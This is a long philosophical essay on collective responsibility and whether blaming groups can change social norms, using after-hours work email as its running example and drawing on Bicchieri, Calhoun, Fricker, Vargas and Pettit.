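# Holding groups responsible in order to change social norms

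## Why some norms change only when many people change together

Collective responsibility is the idea that a group, and not only the individuals in it, can be answerable for a harm. Philosophers have long disputed whether a group can deserve blame, but campaigners, managers and officials already use the idea. They tell a profession, a village or a generation that it is responsible for some practice, hoping that its members will give the practice up together. This makes most sense when a person who gave it up alone would be worse off or achieve nothing.

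Suppose everyone in an office department of forty people answers work messages at night. No contract requires it, and most of them would rather stop. But anyone who stops alone looks lazy next to thirty-nine colleagues who still reply. If all forty stopped at the same time, nobody would stand out and look lazy.

Many real offices come close to this. Giurge and Bohns (2021), in *You Don't Need to Answer Right Away!*, analysed a representative sample of 1,515 US employees and found that 51.1% sent or answered email outside normal working hours. The fear of looking lazy also has some basis. Buechel and Solinas (2025), in *The detachment paradox*, asked managers about a hypothetical worker who had, for instance, set an out-of-office reply or left their devices at home. Managers expected that worker to come back rested and more productive, but still rated them as a weaker candidate for promotion.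 The pattern held across 16 studies with more than 7,800 participants. Buechel's explanation, in the USC Marshall interview *The Hidden Cost of Work-Life Balance*, is that managers see unplugging as a sign that work does not come first, and they value commitment more than output. Because the workers were hypothetical, the ratings don't show how large the penalty is in real careers.

### What makes answering at night a social norm

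Cristina Bicchieri (2014), in *Norms, Conventions, and the Power of Expectations*, defines a social norm by three conditions. People believe that enough of their group follows the rule (an empirical expectation). They believe that enough of the group thinks they ought to follow it, and may punish them if they don't (a normative expectation). And they prefer to follow the rule on condition that they hold both beliefs. A person's threshold is the number of people who count as "enough" for them, and it varies from person to person.

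An office worker replies to messages at ten at night because she believes that her colleagues do too and that they would think less of her if she didn't. If she were persuaded that either belief was false, she would turn off her phone.

Nearly everyone brushes their teeth in the morning, but this is a shared habit. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011), it does not depend on whether one expects others to do the same. A convention, such as which greeting to use with strangers, falls between a shared habit and a social norm. People follow it because others do, and need not believe that others think they ought to. People hold to a moral conviction whatever others do. A doctor who answers calls at night because a patient might die would go on answering after every colleague had stopped. Bicchieri's test is whether people accept what others do as an excuse.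 "I did not pay my dues because nobody pays" is a reasonable excuse for breaking a social norm, but few people would accept the same kind of excuse from a soldier who had killed prisoners.

The definition deliberately leaves out what a person privately thinks of the rule. When private opinion and normative expectation conflict, Bicchieri predicts that people will act on the expectation. The Stanford entry describes social psychology research from 1969 in which Warner and DeFleur similarly found that discriminatory behaviour depended mainly on what people believed society wanted of them, rather than on what they themselves thought right.

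In *Climate Obligations and Social Norms*, the philosopher Stephanie Collins adopts Bicchieri's definition but thinks its talk of beliefs and preferences is misleading, because people mostly follow norms quickly and without thought. They punish lapses with something as slight as a frown or a pause. The workers in the department may never have consciously thought "my colleagues think I ought to reply". This makes a norm harder to change, since people often do not notice that they are enforcing it.

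### Norms that require mass opt-in

Bicchieri uses game theory to show why a disliked norm can last. Her example is honour killing, in which families murder a relative, usually a woman, to remove a supposed stain on the family's name. Obeying the norm harms families terribly, but a family that disobeys alone faces ridicule and ostracism. The office example has the same structure, with far lower stakes. The table ranks the four possible outcomes for one worker.

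| | Everyone else answers at night | Everyone else has stopped |
|---|---|---|
| **This worker answers** | Second best: tired, but in good standing | Third: tired, with no credit for it |
| **This worker stops** | Worst: rested, but looks lazy | Best: rested, and in good standing |

In either column, the worker does better by copying the others. So there are two equilibria, situations in which nobody gains by changing alone: everyone answers, or nobody does. All forty workers prefer the second, but none can bring it about alone. Bicchieri adds that the table leaves out time. Someone who starts a new norm may gain from being among the first, but someone who leaves an old one early only loses by it.

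A norm requires mass opt-in if its benefits appear, or its burdens become bearable, only when a large share of a group adopts it. "No messages after seven" requires mass opt-in because the first person to adopt it takes a risk that the fortieth does not. Flying less requires it for a different reason. Nobody ostracises a person who gives up flying alone, but doing so achieves almost nothing. As Collins notes, the climate harms are almost identical whether one person never flies or flies at every opportunity.

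Collins also doubts that flying is a social norm. Friends and employers may expect people to visit family or attend conferences, but people choose the plane because it is cheap and convenient. If she is right, a campaign against flying would create a norm where there was only a custom, and she argues that this is socially easier for people than breaking an existing norm. In that respect, change is harder in the office, where a norm already exists.

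The office norm may be even harder to change than the table suggests. The top right-hand cell assumes that nobody rewards the one worker who keeps answering after the rest have stopped. Buechel's account of what managers value makes that doubtful, because the last person online might look like the most committed. In that case the department faces a prisoner's dilemma, in which each person gains by breaking ranks although all lose if everyone does. Bicchieri argues that a norm of cooperation, once it exists, brings penalties for breaking ranks, which turn the dilemma back into a game with two equilibria. A company rule can have some of the same effect. HRD's *Punished for disconnecting?* describes one of Buechel and Solinas's studies, in which 200 managers no longer marked down workers who stayed offline when the company had a policy of email-free weekends. Buechel cautions that such a policy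 works only if everyone makes it the norm.

### When most people privately object

In the example, most of the forty would rather stop, but people in their position often do not know this about each other. In pluralistic ignorance, most members of a group privately reject a norm but wrongly believe that the others support it.

Bicchieri explains how a group can come to follow a norm because its members wrongly believe that the others support it. Members look to one another to learn how to behave, but they can see only what others do, not what they think, and nobody speaks frankly for fear of seeming odd or disloyal. Each member then makes a common mistake about motives. Someone who answers messages at night because of pressure assumes that a colleague does so because she wants to. Each member therefore conforms, and the others misread that conformity as support for the norm.

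The Stanford entry on social norms describes a case from 1972 in which every landlord interviewed was willing to rent to an unmarried couple, but the landlords estimated that only half of other landlords would be.

Giurge and Bohns found something similar in work email. They asked 739 public-sector employees in Spain to recall non-urgent messages they had either received or sent outside working hours, and to rate from 1 to 7 how much the sender expected a quick reply. Recipients averaged 3.64 and senders 2.63. The gap appeared in all eight of their experiments, which had 4,004 participants in total, most of whom imagined an email rather than recalling one. When the sender added a brief note saying that no quick answer was necessary, recipients' estimates of the pressure fell. Senders may overstate their own patience, and in one experiment neutral observers gave answers between the two, which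 suggests that both sides misjudge, recipients by more. The finding is narrower than full pluralistic ignorance because it shows that people overestimate what colleagues expect of them, but not whether they dislike the practice.

Bicchieri thinks telling people the truth about each other's opinions is only part of what it takes to end a norm of this kind. People must believe that this information is accurate, and they must also believe that the others are committed to changing, so that nobody will punish them for going first. The two sets of findings about the office show why both matter. Colleagues expect fast replies less than workers fear, so information would help there. But managers do mark down people who unplug, and a worker who learned this would have more reason to keep answering.

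### Three excuses

Anyone in the department who wants to defend going along with the practice has three excuses to choose from.

One excuse is that a single person makes no difference. Writers on climate ethics have examined this excuse most closely, and Collins collects their replies. Derek Parfit held that an act which harms nobody may still be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people. Julia Nefsky argues that there is reason not to help cause a harm, even if one's help does not change whether the harm occurs, provided the help is not superfluous. Other philosophers argue that one flight has a tiny chance of pushing the climate past some disastrous threshold, and that a tiny chance of a very large harm can outweigh the benefit of the trip. They accept that the wrongness of an act depends on the difference it makes, which Parfit and Nefsky deny, but say the difference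 is bigger than it looks. Even if Parfit is right, and every late reply is wrong because it belongs to a harmful set, the first person to stop still bears the full burden of stopping.

Ignorance can also keep a norm in place. A team leader who clears her inbox at eleven at night may never have heard anyone complain. In *Responsibility and Reproach* (1989), the philosopher Cheshire Calhoun considers this kind of wrong in sexist social practices. She argues that when a practice is generally accepted and few people criticise it, participants cannot easily see that it is wrong, and so they are not blameworthy for taking part. But she argues that it can still be reasonable to reproach them, meaning to express blame to them, because moral standards become public, and people feel bound by them, only where failing to meet them draws reproach.

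The last excuse is pressure from everyone else, and its strength depends on what the pressure leads a person to do. Some men who killed a sister or daughter for the family's honour said in their confessions that relatives and neighbours expected it. This pressure explains the killings but does not excuse them. Answering a message at ten at night is much more like not paying one's dues, and pressure is a serious excuse in such cases.

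These three excuses are weaker when a whole department offers them than when one worker does. The forty workers can't say that what they do together makes no difference. It is also harder for them to blame pressure from colleagues, because they are the ones putting pressure on one another. Ignorance can still excuse the whole group, but only until somebody tells them. This makes it tempting to address the group.

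### What "responsible" can mean

Calling a group responsible can mean several things. Backward-looking responsibility means being answerable, and possibly blameworthy, for something already done or allowed. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Responsibility* (2005), most philosophers mean this when they discuss groups. Forward-looking responsibility means being charged with improving a state of affairs, whoever caused it. Unlike an ordinary obligation, which names the act, it leaves the responsible party to judge how to achieve this. The entry credits Robert Goodin with the point that the two kinds of responsibility can fall on different people, because whoever caused a harm may no longer be the one who can put it right. For example, the present staff can end the night messages even if a long-retired director began them.

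Being responsible also differs from being held responsible. Whether the department is to blame for its night messages is a question of fact about what its members did, knew and could have done. Holding them responsible is something other people do, at a particular time and usually for a purpose. Fairness ordinarily requires holding people responsible only for what they are responsible for. But according to the entry on collective responsibility, the consequences of blaming a group may count heavily in deciding whether to blame it, even if they are irrelevant to whether it is responsible.

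An organised group has procedures for deciding and acting as one. The philosopher Peter French's criteria for such a group are ways of choosing a joint course of action, standards of conduct that the group enforces on its members, and defined roles that carry powers. A company meets all three and can adopt an email-free weekend within days. An unorganised group consists of people who share a feature or a practice but have no way of deciding together, such as air travellers, a generation, or all the people in an industry who answer messages at night. Philosophers disagree about whether such a group can be responsible for anything, although it is often the group campaigners most want to reach.

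Suppose someone at the department's Monday meeting says, "We are all responsible for this." She may be blaming her colleagues and herself for what they did to each other, because they should have known better. She is wrong if the excuses hold. She may instead mean, without accusing anyone, that ending the practice is now their job. That is a mistake if the forty cannot end it, or if the company could do it far more easily. Or she may be trying to get people to act by speaking in front of everyone, so that each person sees the others hear it and begins to think that they might stop. In that case she may sound as if she is blaming people, but she chose the words for their effect and might have said them even if she privately thought that nobody in the room deserved much blame.

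The last of these, blaming a group in order to change what its members do, is the hardest to defend and the most interesting to test. Can it be right when each member may have a good excuse? And do the members respond by changing together, or do they take offence and carry on?

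## Philosophical arguments that blame can be aimed at the future

Philosophers who defend blame by its effects have mostly considered one person blaming another, and their arguments have to work in that case before they can be applied to groups. The simplest is the moral influence theory, which Moritz Schlick, a leading figure in the Vienna Circle of philosophers, put forward in 1930. Schlick held that asking who is responsible for an act means asking whom we should punish or reward so that punishment and reward achieve their purpose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* quotes his view that retaliation for past wrongs "ought no longer to be defended in cultivated society".

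Suppose a team leader answers email at eleven at night and her team starts replying late too. On Schlick's theory, she is responsible because blaming her would stop this. If a mail server fault had instead delayed messages she wrote at noon, blaming her would change nothing, and she would not be responsible. The theory therefore agrees with ordinary judgments in many cases without settling whether people have free will. Blame can affect what she does tonight even if causes from before her birth determined what she did last night.

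J. J. C. Smart gave the theory its best-known later form in 1961. He held that blame combines a negative assessment of the behaviour, which he called dispraise, with the claim that the person would have refrained if they had had a motive to. Any penalty that follows is meant to supply that motive.

Schlick's view is appealing to anyone who wants to change a norm, because it implies that "we are all responsible for this" is true more or less whenever saying it would get people to stop.

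### The wrong kind of reason

That also makes the theory hard to believe. Suppose a manager knew that publicly scolding the newest recruit, who has never sent a late message, would frighten everyone else into stopping. The good effects would then count in favour of blaming someone who had done nothing. R. Jay Wallace, a philosopher at Berkeley, objects more broadly that blame involves attitudes such as resentment, which concern a particular person and what that person did. A theory based on good outcomes has to consider everyone the response might influence, so he thinks it leaves out the attitude central to blame.

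P. F. Strawson's 1962 essay "Freedom and Resentment" did much to put the theory out of favour. Strawson began with resentment, gratitude and similar feelings, which he called reactive attitudes. We feel them in response to the goodwill, indifference or contempt that other people show us. A hand hurts as much when someone treads on it by accident as when they do it out of contempt, but only the contempt calls for resentment. Responding in this way treats others as fellow participants in social life. Strawson contrasted this with the objective attitude. *A Social Practice Account of Responsible Persons* (Calhoun 2024) describes people seen in this second way as objects to manage by pressing the right causal levers. Strawson granted that blame helps to regulate behaviour, but he objected that this benefit is the wrong sort of basis for the practice, because people who blame each other do not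 take themselves to be regulating behaviour.

Later philosophers put the point in terms of kinds of reason. If you were afraid of a lion and then noticed that it was stuffed, a rich eccentric's offer of a thousand pounds to go on being afraid would give you a reason to work yourself up into fear, but the lion would be no more dangerous. Similarly, if your colleagues would change their habits as soon as you thought them blameworthy, you would have a reason to get yourself to think so, but no evidence that they are blameworthy. Most philosophers in the field accept this. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Conditions of Moral Responsibility* reports that nearly every theorist of what a person must know in order to be responsible treats praise and blame as fitting only in response to something about the person or their past conduct.

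The objection works very well against judging someone blameworthy, or resenting them, because doing so would be useful. It works less well against reproach, because reproaching someone is an act, and the effects of an act are normally a good reason to do it. A useful reproach may still be unfair or dishonest, but those are different complaints and need their own arguments.

### Defending the practice instead of the verdict

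In a 2013 book, Manuel Vargas also appeals to effects, but he uses them to justify the practice of blame as a whole rather than each act of blaming. Football has penalty kicks because they make for a better game, but a referee who awards one to make a particular match more exciting is cheating. Similarly, whether the team leader deserves blame for last night depends on the practice's rules about who deserves blame and for what.

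Vargas also counts a narrower range of effects than Schlick does. According to Holroyd's *Two Ways of Socializing Moral Responsibility*, Vargas defends blame because it cultivates people who notice moral considerations and govern themselves by them. Scaring a department into silence after seven would not cultivate such people. Holroyd finds the older theory "coldly manipulative" because it bypasses the capacities that moral criticism ought to engage. Strawson suggested that we could not give up our reactive attitudes even if we tried. Vargas replies that this, if true, would explain why we have the practice but would not justify it.

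A two-level view deals with the case of the innocent recruit, since no rule of the practice permits blaming her. It also answers the wrong-kind-of-reason objection, because each verdict rests on what the person did. But it has a serious drawback for campaigners, because on this view the fact that blaming a group would change a norm is no reason to think the group blameworthy.

The effects of blame can still help set the rules for who counts as responsible. Vargas thinks that how alert to moral reasons someone must be to count as responsible in a given situation depends on which standard would best help people become more alert. One of his examples is stereotype threat, in which a reminder of a stereotype about one's group causes stress and worsens performance. On his view, whether a person in that state is responsible depends on whether a system that held people responsible in such conditions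 would be better at cultivating moral sensitivity. A workplace could reason this way about the excuse "I didn't know it bothered anyone". It might accept the excuse this year, then stop accepting it once everyone has discussed messages sent at night.

Holroyd points out that Vargas's account has the odd consequence that a person whose circumstances block her sensitivity to some reason is not a responsible agent in that matter at all, rather than a responsible agent with an excuse. So if a norm keeps people from seeing the harm it does, there could be a whole department in which nobody can be held responsible on that subject.

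Derk Pereboom goes further and denies that anyone deserves blame. He would keep some of our blaming practices because they protect potential victims, repair relationships and help people to improve morally. The wrong-kind-of-reason objection does not apply to this position, because it makes no claim about desert. But someone who holds it can't tell the forty that they deserve blame, which is what many people who blame groups want to say.

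### Blame that helps to make itself true

Victoria McGeer agrees with Vargas about why we should have the practice but has a different view of the people involved. She thinks being responsive to reasons includes being able to become responsive to them. She and Philip Pettit, who has also argued for holding organised groups responsible, compare this to an immune system, which fights the diseases it already recognises and can learn to fight new ones. People learn largely from an audience, meaning people whose opinion of their conduct matters to them. A person who cannot yet see a reason may come to see it because someone she respects expects her to. So holding a person responsible may help to build an ability that we seem to take for granted when we do it.

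Holroyd, who defends a version of this view, points out that it is optimistic about audiences, since some are uncritical. The team leader's thirty-nine colleagues reply promptly and never complain, so she learns that messaging them at eleven at night is fine. Holroyd considers two ways of reading McGeer. If only the audience that a person can realistically expect to face counts, an uncritical one gives her fewer chances to learn. If the audience includes critics she could meet but probably won't, she is responsible for more, but only because of conversations that may never happen. If a colleague objects at the Monday meeting, this difficulty goes away, because the team leader then has an actual critical audience.

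Bernard Williams described how blame can give a person the reason that the blamer says she already had. He called this a proleptic mechanism, meaning that it treats something as already so before it is. Suppose a colleague tells the team leader, "You knew this would land in the middle of people's evenings." She had never thought about their evenings. But she wants this colleague's respect, so the remark stings, and the next time she has a late idea she thinks about who will receive it. By then, her colleagues' evenings have become a reason for her.

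In *What's the Point of Blame?*, Fricker (2014) reconstructs Williams's brief remarks and says that the mechanism works only if the blamed person already has a general wish to be someone the blamer respects. Colleagues and members of the same congregation or profession often have this wish towards one another. A frequent flyer who thinks climate campaigners are cranks does not have it towards them, so their reproach probably won't affect him.

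Fricker builds a fuller theory around what she calls communicative blame, in which a wronged person lets the wrongdoer know, with feeling, that they are at fault. Her example is neighbours who promised to walk your dog while you were away and didn't. She argues that the point of blaming them is to make them feel remorse, by which she means a painful understanding of the wrong they did. Regretting the consequences, such as your refusing to water their plants, isn't enough. If they feel remorse, you and they will see the matter more alike, and they may act differently next time. The accused can also reply, and may turn out to be right. Fricker imagines someone who accuses a close friend of disloyalty and is then persuaded that she overreacted to a remark.

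This answers the charge that blaming people for the sake of its effects is always manipulation, because someone who tries to get the neighbours to understand what they did is treating them as people who can understand it. But Fricker puts conditions on the practice, and one of them rules out the most interesting cases for social norms. It must be reasonable to expect the person to have acted differently, known the facts, and grasped the moral significance of the behaviour. If their culture did not offer them the ideas they would have needed, blame is out of place. On her theory, communicative blame can achieve nothing in such a case, because someone who is not to blame and comes to understand correctly what they did will not feel remorse, since remorse would be a mistake.

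Fricker borrows another idea from Williams to describe what they might feel instead. Williams imagined a careful lorry driver who, through terrible luck, runs over a child. The driver is not at fault, but he will feel something that no bystander feels, which Williams called agent-regret, and he may want to make amends. Perhaps a man who learns that a habit he shared with everyone he knew was hurting people should feel something similar. That feeling would be enough to make him stop. But reproach seems a strange way to bring it about, since nobody should reproach the lorry driver.

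Other philosophers explain blame by what it does in relationships and groups. Wallace, in *The Politics of Grievance and Other Pathologies of Influence*, accepts that blame causes friction but argues that it also has a constructive role in relationships that people value, where it gives the parties obligations to one another. He denies, though, that blame is just a way of doing good. Brink and Nelkin (2024) discuss the view that different cases of blame are united by their functions, which include moral communication between the wronged person and the wrongdoer, as well as identifying breaches of a norm and reinforcing that norm. For a group, this last function may matter most, since everyone who hears the blame learns what the norm is. But it assumes that the norm already exists, whereas somebody who blames the department for its night messages is trying to create one.

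### Calhoun's argument for reproaching people who have an excuse

Calhoun's *Responsibility and reproach* addresses this situation, arguing that critics can reasonably reproach people who are not to blame. The argument starts from the many sexist and exploitative practices that feminists had documented. One would expect many people to be guilty of them, but most of those who took part were ordinary men and boys doing what was conventional. It seemed wrong to blame them all and equally wrong to let the practices go unchallenged.

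Calhoun distinguishes two kinds of moral context, which Krawec (2014) explains in *Relating Responsibly*, a prize essay that follows Calhoun's argument closely before attacking it. In a normal context, people share a moral language, mostly agree about the rules, and reason in similar ways. A man who steals a bicycle in that context can't excuse himself by saying he didn't know stealing was wrong. In an abnormal context, one part of society has gained moral knowledge faster than the rest can take it in. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Moral Psychology* gives the example of feminists working with ideas that most people had never encountered, such as the comparison of marriage to prostitution.

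She then argues that ignorance excuses people in an abnormal context. When everyone around a man is ignorant too, nothing prompts him to reflect, so we can't say he ought to have known better. His behaviour also need not come from a bad character. Someone who calls grown women "girls" because everybody he knows does may be kind and conscientious in every other way.

Calhoun argues that it can still be right to reproach such a man, though most people would infer otherwise. The problem arises when the excuse covers everyone. Excusing one bicycle thief who was perhaps delirious doesn't weaken the rule against theft, because everybody still knows the rule. But if critics excuse one man for a sexist habit, and then every other man with the same excuse, the habit continues and appears to be permitted.

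Reproach, in contrast, teaches the man that the behaviour is wrong, gives him a motive to stop, and treats him as someone who can work out for himself how to live, whereas excusing him treats him as a product of his upbringing. Information alone would not make him feel bound to stop. He could read a leaflet saying that some women object to "girl", find it interesting, and carry on, as he might after reading about another country's table manners. If a colleague reproaches him, he learns that she expects him to stop and will hold it against him if he doesn't. In Bicchieri's terms, she has given him and anyone who overhears evidence of a normative expectation. One person's reproach is rather weak evidence of what a whole group expects, though, which is a reason for several people to speak.

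Calhoun concludes that, in an abnormal context, whether we are entitled to reproach someone does not depend on whether they are blameworthy. Krawec reads her as accepting a hard choice. Reproaching people who should have known better is justified but pointless, since they already know what it would teach, while reproach that has a point is aimed at people who could not have known better and so isn't justified in the ordinary way. Progress will usually require reproaching people who could not have known better.

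Half of that choice looks doubtful. People who know that something is wrong often need reproach more than anyone, because they lack motivation. Most of the forty already dislike the night messages, but they have no assurance that the others will stop. If pressure from colleagues only partly excuses them, some reproach could be both deserved and useful. Calhoun's argument fits the team leader, who has never heard a complaint, much better than it fits the colleagues who complain in private but still reply within five minutes.

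### Is it fair, and is it honest?

One way to resist Calhoun is to deny that the ignorant have an excuse. Michele Moody-Adams argues that much supposed cultural ignorance is affected ignorance, which means choosing not to know what one can and should know. She says people ask no questions when they suspect something and then blame their culture, even though cultures last only because individuals keep them going, and individuals often depart from them. Naomi Zack and Anita Superson are stricter. They think the basic equality of persons is a simple matter, and that members of privileged groups have to know it and act on it whatever their society has taught them. Tracy Isaacs takes a position between Moody-Adams and Calhoun. She agrees that culture is not always an excuse, but thinks some moral discoveries, like scientific ones, are out of reach until they have spread.

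Isaacs seems right that the answer varies. A team leader who has noticed tired faces and deliberately not asked about them is in a different position from one who works in another city and sees only cheerful replies. But a person who reproaches a group usually cannot tell which members deserve it, so any general reproach will fall on some who do and some who don't.

It may still be unfair to reproach people who have an excuse. Kelly (2018), in *What Is an Excuse?*, separates the judgement that an act is wrong from the judgement that the person who did it is to blame. The man who says "girl" did act wrongly, even if he has an excuse, so Calhoun's critic is not quite doing what the manager did to the new recruit, who had done nothing. Calhoun's argument therefore doesn't justify reproaching people who take no part in a practice, which is a serious limit when the target is a whole profession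 or generation.

Still, the man has an unpleasant few minutes that, on Calhoun's own account, he did nothing to deserve. This is easier to accept because his discomfort is usually small compared with the harm the practice does to the people subjected to it. The reproach also warns him that he no longer has an excuse, so he is better placed than someone who first learns of the standard when he is punished under it. If this warning is a large part of what makes the reproach fair, the first reproach should be mild and come with an explanation.

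Honesty is a harder problem, because reproaching someone expresses blame. If the critic privately thinks that the man has an excuse, she seems to be expressing a judgement she doesn't hold. Williams's mechanism requires no pretence, because the blamer may sincerely believe that the other person had the reason and ignored it. But Calhoun's critic has read the argument and knows that this isn't true of the man.

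One test is to imagine the critic saying aloud, "I don't think you were to blame for this, but I am reproaching you because it will help." She could not consistently add something like "you ought to have known better." But she could still say much of what Calhoun wants: that the word is demeaning, that she expects him to stop using it, and that she will think less of him if he goes on. All of this is true and has force. It tells him the standard and shows him that someone means to hold him to it, without accusing him over the past. I think Calhoun's argument is strongest when read as a defence of making demands with some heat, and weaker as a defence of telling people that they are guilty when they aren't.

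Krawec tries to avoid the choice by changing what "blameworthy" means. Following T. M. Scanlon, Krawec counts a person as blameworthy when an act shows something about their attitudes that damages the relations others can have with them. A sexist joke can do that whether or not the joker knew better, so he can be blameworthy and the reproach can have a point. This resolves the dilemma but not the worry about fairness, because a joker who could not have known better may have damaged a relationship, and it is still an open question whether he deserves a hard time for it.

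Others accept Calhoun's aim but doubt her method. Isaacs also wants to move from a context where ignorance excuses people to one where it doesn't, but through dialogue in which feminists and members of disadvantaged groups challenge the traditional view. She thinks this has happened with gender-neutral pronouns, since nobody who writes for a living can now claim not to have heard of them. Samantha Brennan, writing about small slights that add up, would raise awareness of them without tracing each one to a culprit. Robin Zheng argues that we can expect people to deal with the effects of their unconscious biases without treating those biases as a reflection of who they are. She adds that people are more likely to do better when nobody accuses them of sexism. Fricker, too, suggests that if blame only breeds resentment, we can leave out the accusation and tell the person how the behaviour affected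 us. Whether reproach makes groups defensive is a question for experiments.

### Resentment while a norm is changing

Van Schoelandt (2018), in *Moral Accountability and Social Norms*, argues that holding people morally accountable depends on norms they already share. On this account, resentment is fitting only if the demand behind it is justified and the person we resent could reasonably be expected to recognise it. People disagree too much about morality for us to expect them to recognise a demand that exists only in moral theory. We can expect them to recognise a social norm, because everyone knows the norm and knows that others know it.

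Critics might reply that we can resent a murderer whether or not he recognises the rule against murder. Van Schoelandt answers that murderers nearly always know the rule, or reasonably should. Where they don't, because of severe mental illness or intense indoctrination, resentment becomes less fitting.

When a norm is new, people of goodwill can easily break a rule that others think is obvious. In the first week of "no messages after seven", some of the department have missed the announcement, and nobody is sure whether the rule covers a one-line thank-you or a client in another time zone. Van Schoelandt gives a real case. In 2017 the philosopher Rebecca Tuvel published an article that mentioned, in a parenthesis, the former name of a well-known trans woman, and an open letter called for its retraction partly on that ground. Tuvel's work supported transgender people, and Van Schoelandt finds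 it very plausible that she did not realise the new norm extended that far.

Under the old norm, everyone still knows that they are supposed to answer at night, but if that demand isn't justified, a colleague who resents the first person to stop is also making a mistake. So for a while, nobody in the department can fittingly resent anyone for answering or for not answering. Yet this is when a reformer most needs the new rule to have some force, because people are watching to see whether anyone will enforce it.

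Van Schoelandt's condition also leaves some victims of widely accepted wrongs without a fitting target for their resentment. Victims do not always have to wait for society to recognise the wrong, because the condition depends on what a person would recognise if they reasoned somewhat better than they do, and a little more thought might reveal quite a lot. But some readers will reject the condition because of the victims it still leaves out.

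Calhoun and Van Schoelandt both think that the usual grounds for blame are missing when a standard is not common knowledge. Calhoun adds that people may still demand that others follow it, and nothing in Van Schoelandt's account of resentment forbids that. He himself notes that people sometimes impose sanctions for strategic reasons, without resentment. Groups that can meet, unlike air travellers, can also make a standard common knowledge by agreeing on it. If the forty agree at their Monday meeting on the rule, a start date and a list of exceptions, then by Tuesday everyone recognises the demand and anyone who sends a late message can fairly be blamed.

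### Responding to a norm by resisting it

Calhoun's more recent work has moved away from blame. In lectures at Tilburg University in 2022, she argued that being accountable involves more than being liable to blame, and that accountability is only one part of being a responsible person. Responsible people also reliably follow the ordinary norms of the practices they belong to. Calhoun calls this compliance responsibility, and it allows strangers to fall asleep near each other on a train. Responsible people also sometimes take responsibility by doing good things that nobody could require of them. An example might be the first person in the department to switch off her phone and tell everyone that she has.

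Compliance responsibility is a poor fit for norms that ought to be abandoned, since it would count an employee who replies at ten every night as responsible for following such a norm. Holroyd and Jones (2026) develop this objection in *Responsibly Navigating Social Practices*. Calhoun's account assumes that the norms of a practice are settled and understood, and she admits that it takes a rosy view in treating them as good. Holroyd and Jones give two examples where following the norms is impossible or undesirable. At a dinner party, norms may conflict, so that a guest who satisfies one breaks another. The practice of dividing bathrooms into men's and women's excludes some people, however well they know the rule. Holroyd and Jones propose that responsible people are norm-responsive, which means that they understand the norms around them and respond to them well, often by complying and sometimes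 by resisting.

This changes what a reproach over night messages can reasonably be about. The workers followed a rule faithfully, so the complaint has to be that they didn't ask whether they should. That is more demanding than a complaint about breaking a rule, because people would have to recognize the norm as a norm, which is difficult when they obey it without thinking, and then face the consequences of breaking it.

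Holroyd and Jones take from Karen Stohr the observation that people signal their willingness to follow a practice, as when a British person asks "is this the queue?" in front of what is obviously a queue. People who resist a practice also need to signal that they are doing so. A worker who stops replying to evening messages without explanation looks careless, and her colleagues don't learn what she thinks of the norm. If her automatic reply says that she doesn't read messages after seven and doesn't expect anyone else to, she makes the new standard public without reproaching anybody, and her colleagues learn that she stopped on purpose and that they could stop too.

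## Philosophical arguments about which groups can be held responsible

A colleague who objects to the night messages can reproach the team leader, who is one person and can answer back. If she reproaches the department, it is less clear whom she is blaming. All forty members might be at fault, or only a few, or the department itself might be to blame in a way that doesn't reduce to its members' faults. Philosophers disagree about whether this last kind of blame is possible, and those who think it is disagree about whether the group has to be organised.

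### Blaming a company

In a 2007 essay, Philip Pettit gave a well-known defence of blaming organised groups. He sets three conditions that make an agent fit to be held responsible for a choice. Something good or bad, or right or wrong, must be at stake. The agent must be able to judge which options are better, which takes understanding and evidence. The agent must also have enough control to act on that judgement. A dog that soils the carpet has caused the mess, but it makes no sense to blame the dog, because it can't judge that soiling carpets is wrong.

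A company can meet these conditions only if it is an agent, and "the company thinks" is often just a short way of talking about the people in it. Pettit tries to show that it can be more than that. Imagine a firm that its workers own and run. They must decide whether to give up a pay rise in order to buy a guard against electrocution. They agree to vote on three questions, and to buy the guard if a majority says yes to each. Three of them vote like this:

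| | Is the danger serious? | Would the guard work? | Is the loss of pay bearable? | So should we give up the rise? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Worker A** | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| **Worker B** | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| **Worker C** | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| **The firm** | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Every worker opposes giving up the pay rise, but the firm gives it up. If the workers had also voted on whether to give it up, the firm's views would have been inconsistent. Pettit and Christian List proved that, on connected questions like these, no rule that settles each question purely by the members' views on that question can guarantee consistent answers, unless one person decides everything. So to act sensibly, a group must sometimes hold a view that most of its members reject, and Pettit takes this to show that the group is an agent in its own right. If the families of the lowest-paid workers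 complain about the lost rise, each worker can truthfully say that he or she was against giving it up, which leaves only the firm to blame.

An old objection to holding groups responsible is that individuals control everything a group does. Pope Innocent IV used a similar argument in 1246 to conclude that the Church could not excommunicate a corporate body, and Thomas Aquinas agreed. Pettit answers that an individual and a group can control the same act in different ways. He compares this to a flask that breaks when the water in it boils. One molecule cracks the glass, but the boiling made it almost certain that some molecule would. Similarly, a company that promotes whoever answers messages at midnight makes sure that somebody will, even though any particular employee can refuse.

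Pettit also thinks that blaming only individuals would leave nobody responsible for some wrongs. Like the forty colleagues, the members may all have the excuses of ignorance, pressure, and making no difference alone. People could even set up companies to do harm that nobody would have to answer for.

Govert den Hartogh, a Dutch legal philosopher, replied in 2009 that blaming a company is either redundant or unfair. The ferry Herald of Free Enterprise capsized in 1987, killing nearly 200 people, after the company that ran it had let its procedures become sloppy. A fine on the company would have fallen on shareholders, on staff who lost pay rises, and perhaps on later passengers. It would have been unfair to any of them who didn't deserve it, and redundant for any who did, since the law could have held them responsible as individuals. Den Hartogh would instead give the people best placed to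 change a company's procedures a duty to do so, and blame them personally if they fail.

Pettit replied that people who carry out a harmful decision are to blame in proportion to their part in it, but that every member with any say in a group also shares in the group's responsibility. He asked whether it would be any fairer to let groups do harm that nobody answers for. Still, den Hartogh's proposal suits the night messages well, since some director probably has the power to write a rule against them. It is less useful against a norm that runs through a whole industry or generation, where nobody is in charge.

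### Blaming a group so that it will organise

Pettit ends his essay with groups that fail his conditions for responsibility. He starts with the example of parents who let their teenage son hold a party and tell him they will hold him responsible for any damage his friends do. They know he may not be able to control his friends yet, but treating him as responsible gives him a reason to develop that ability.

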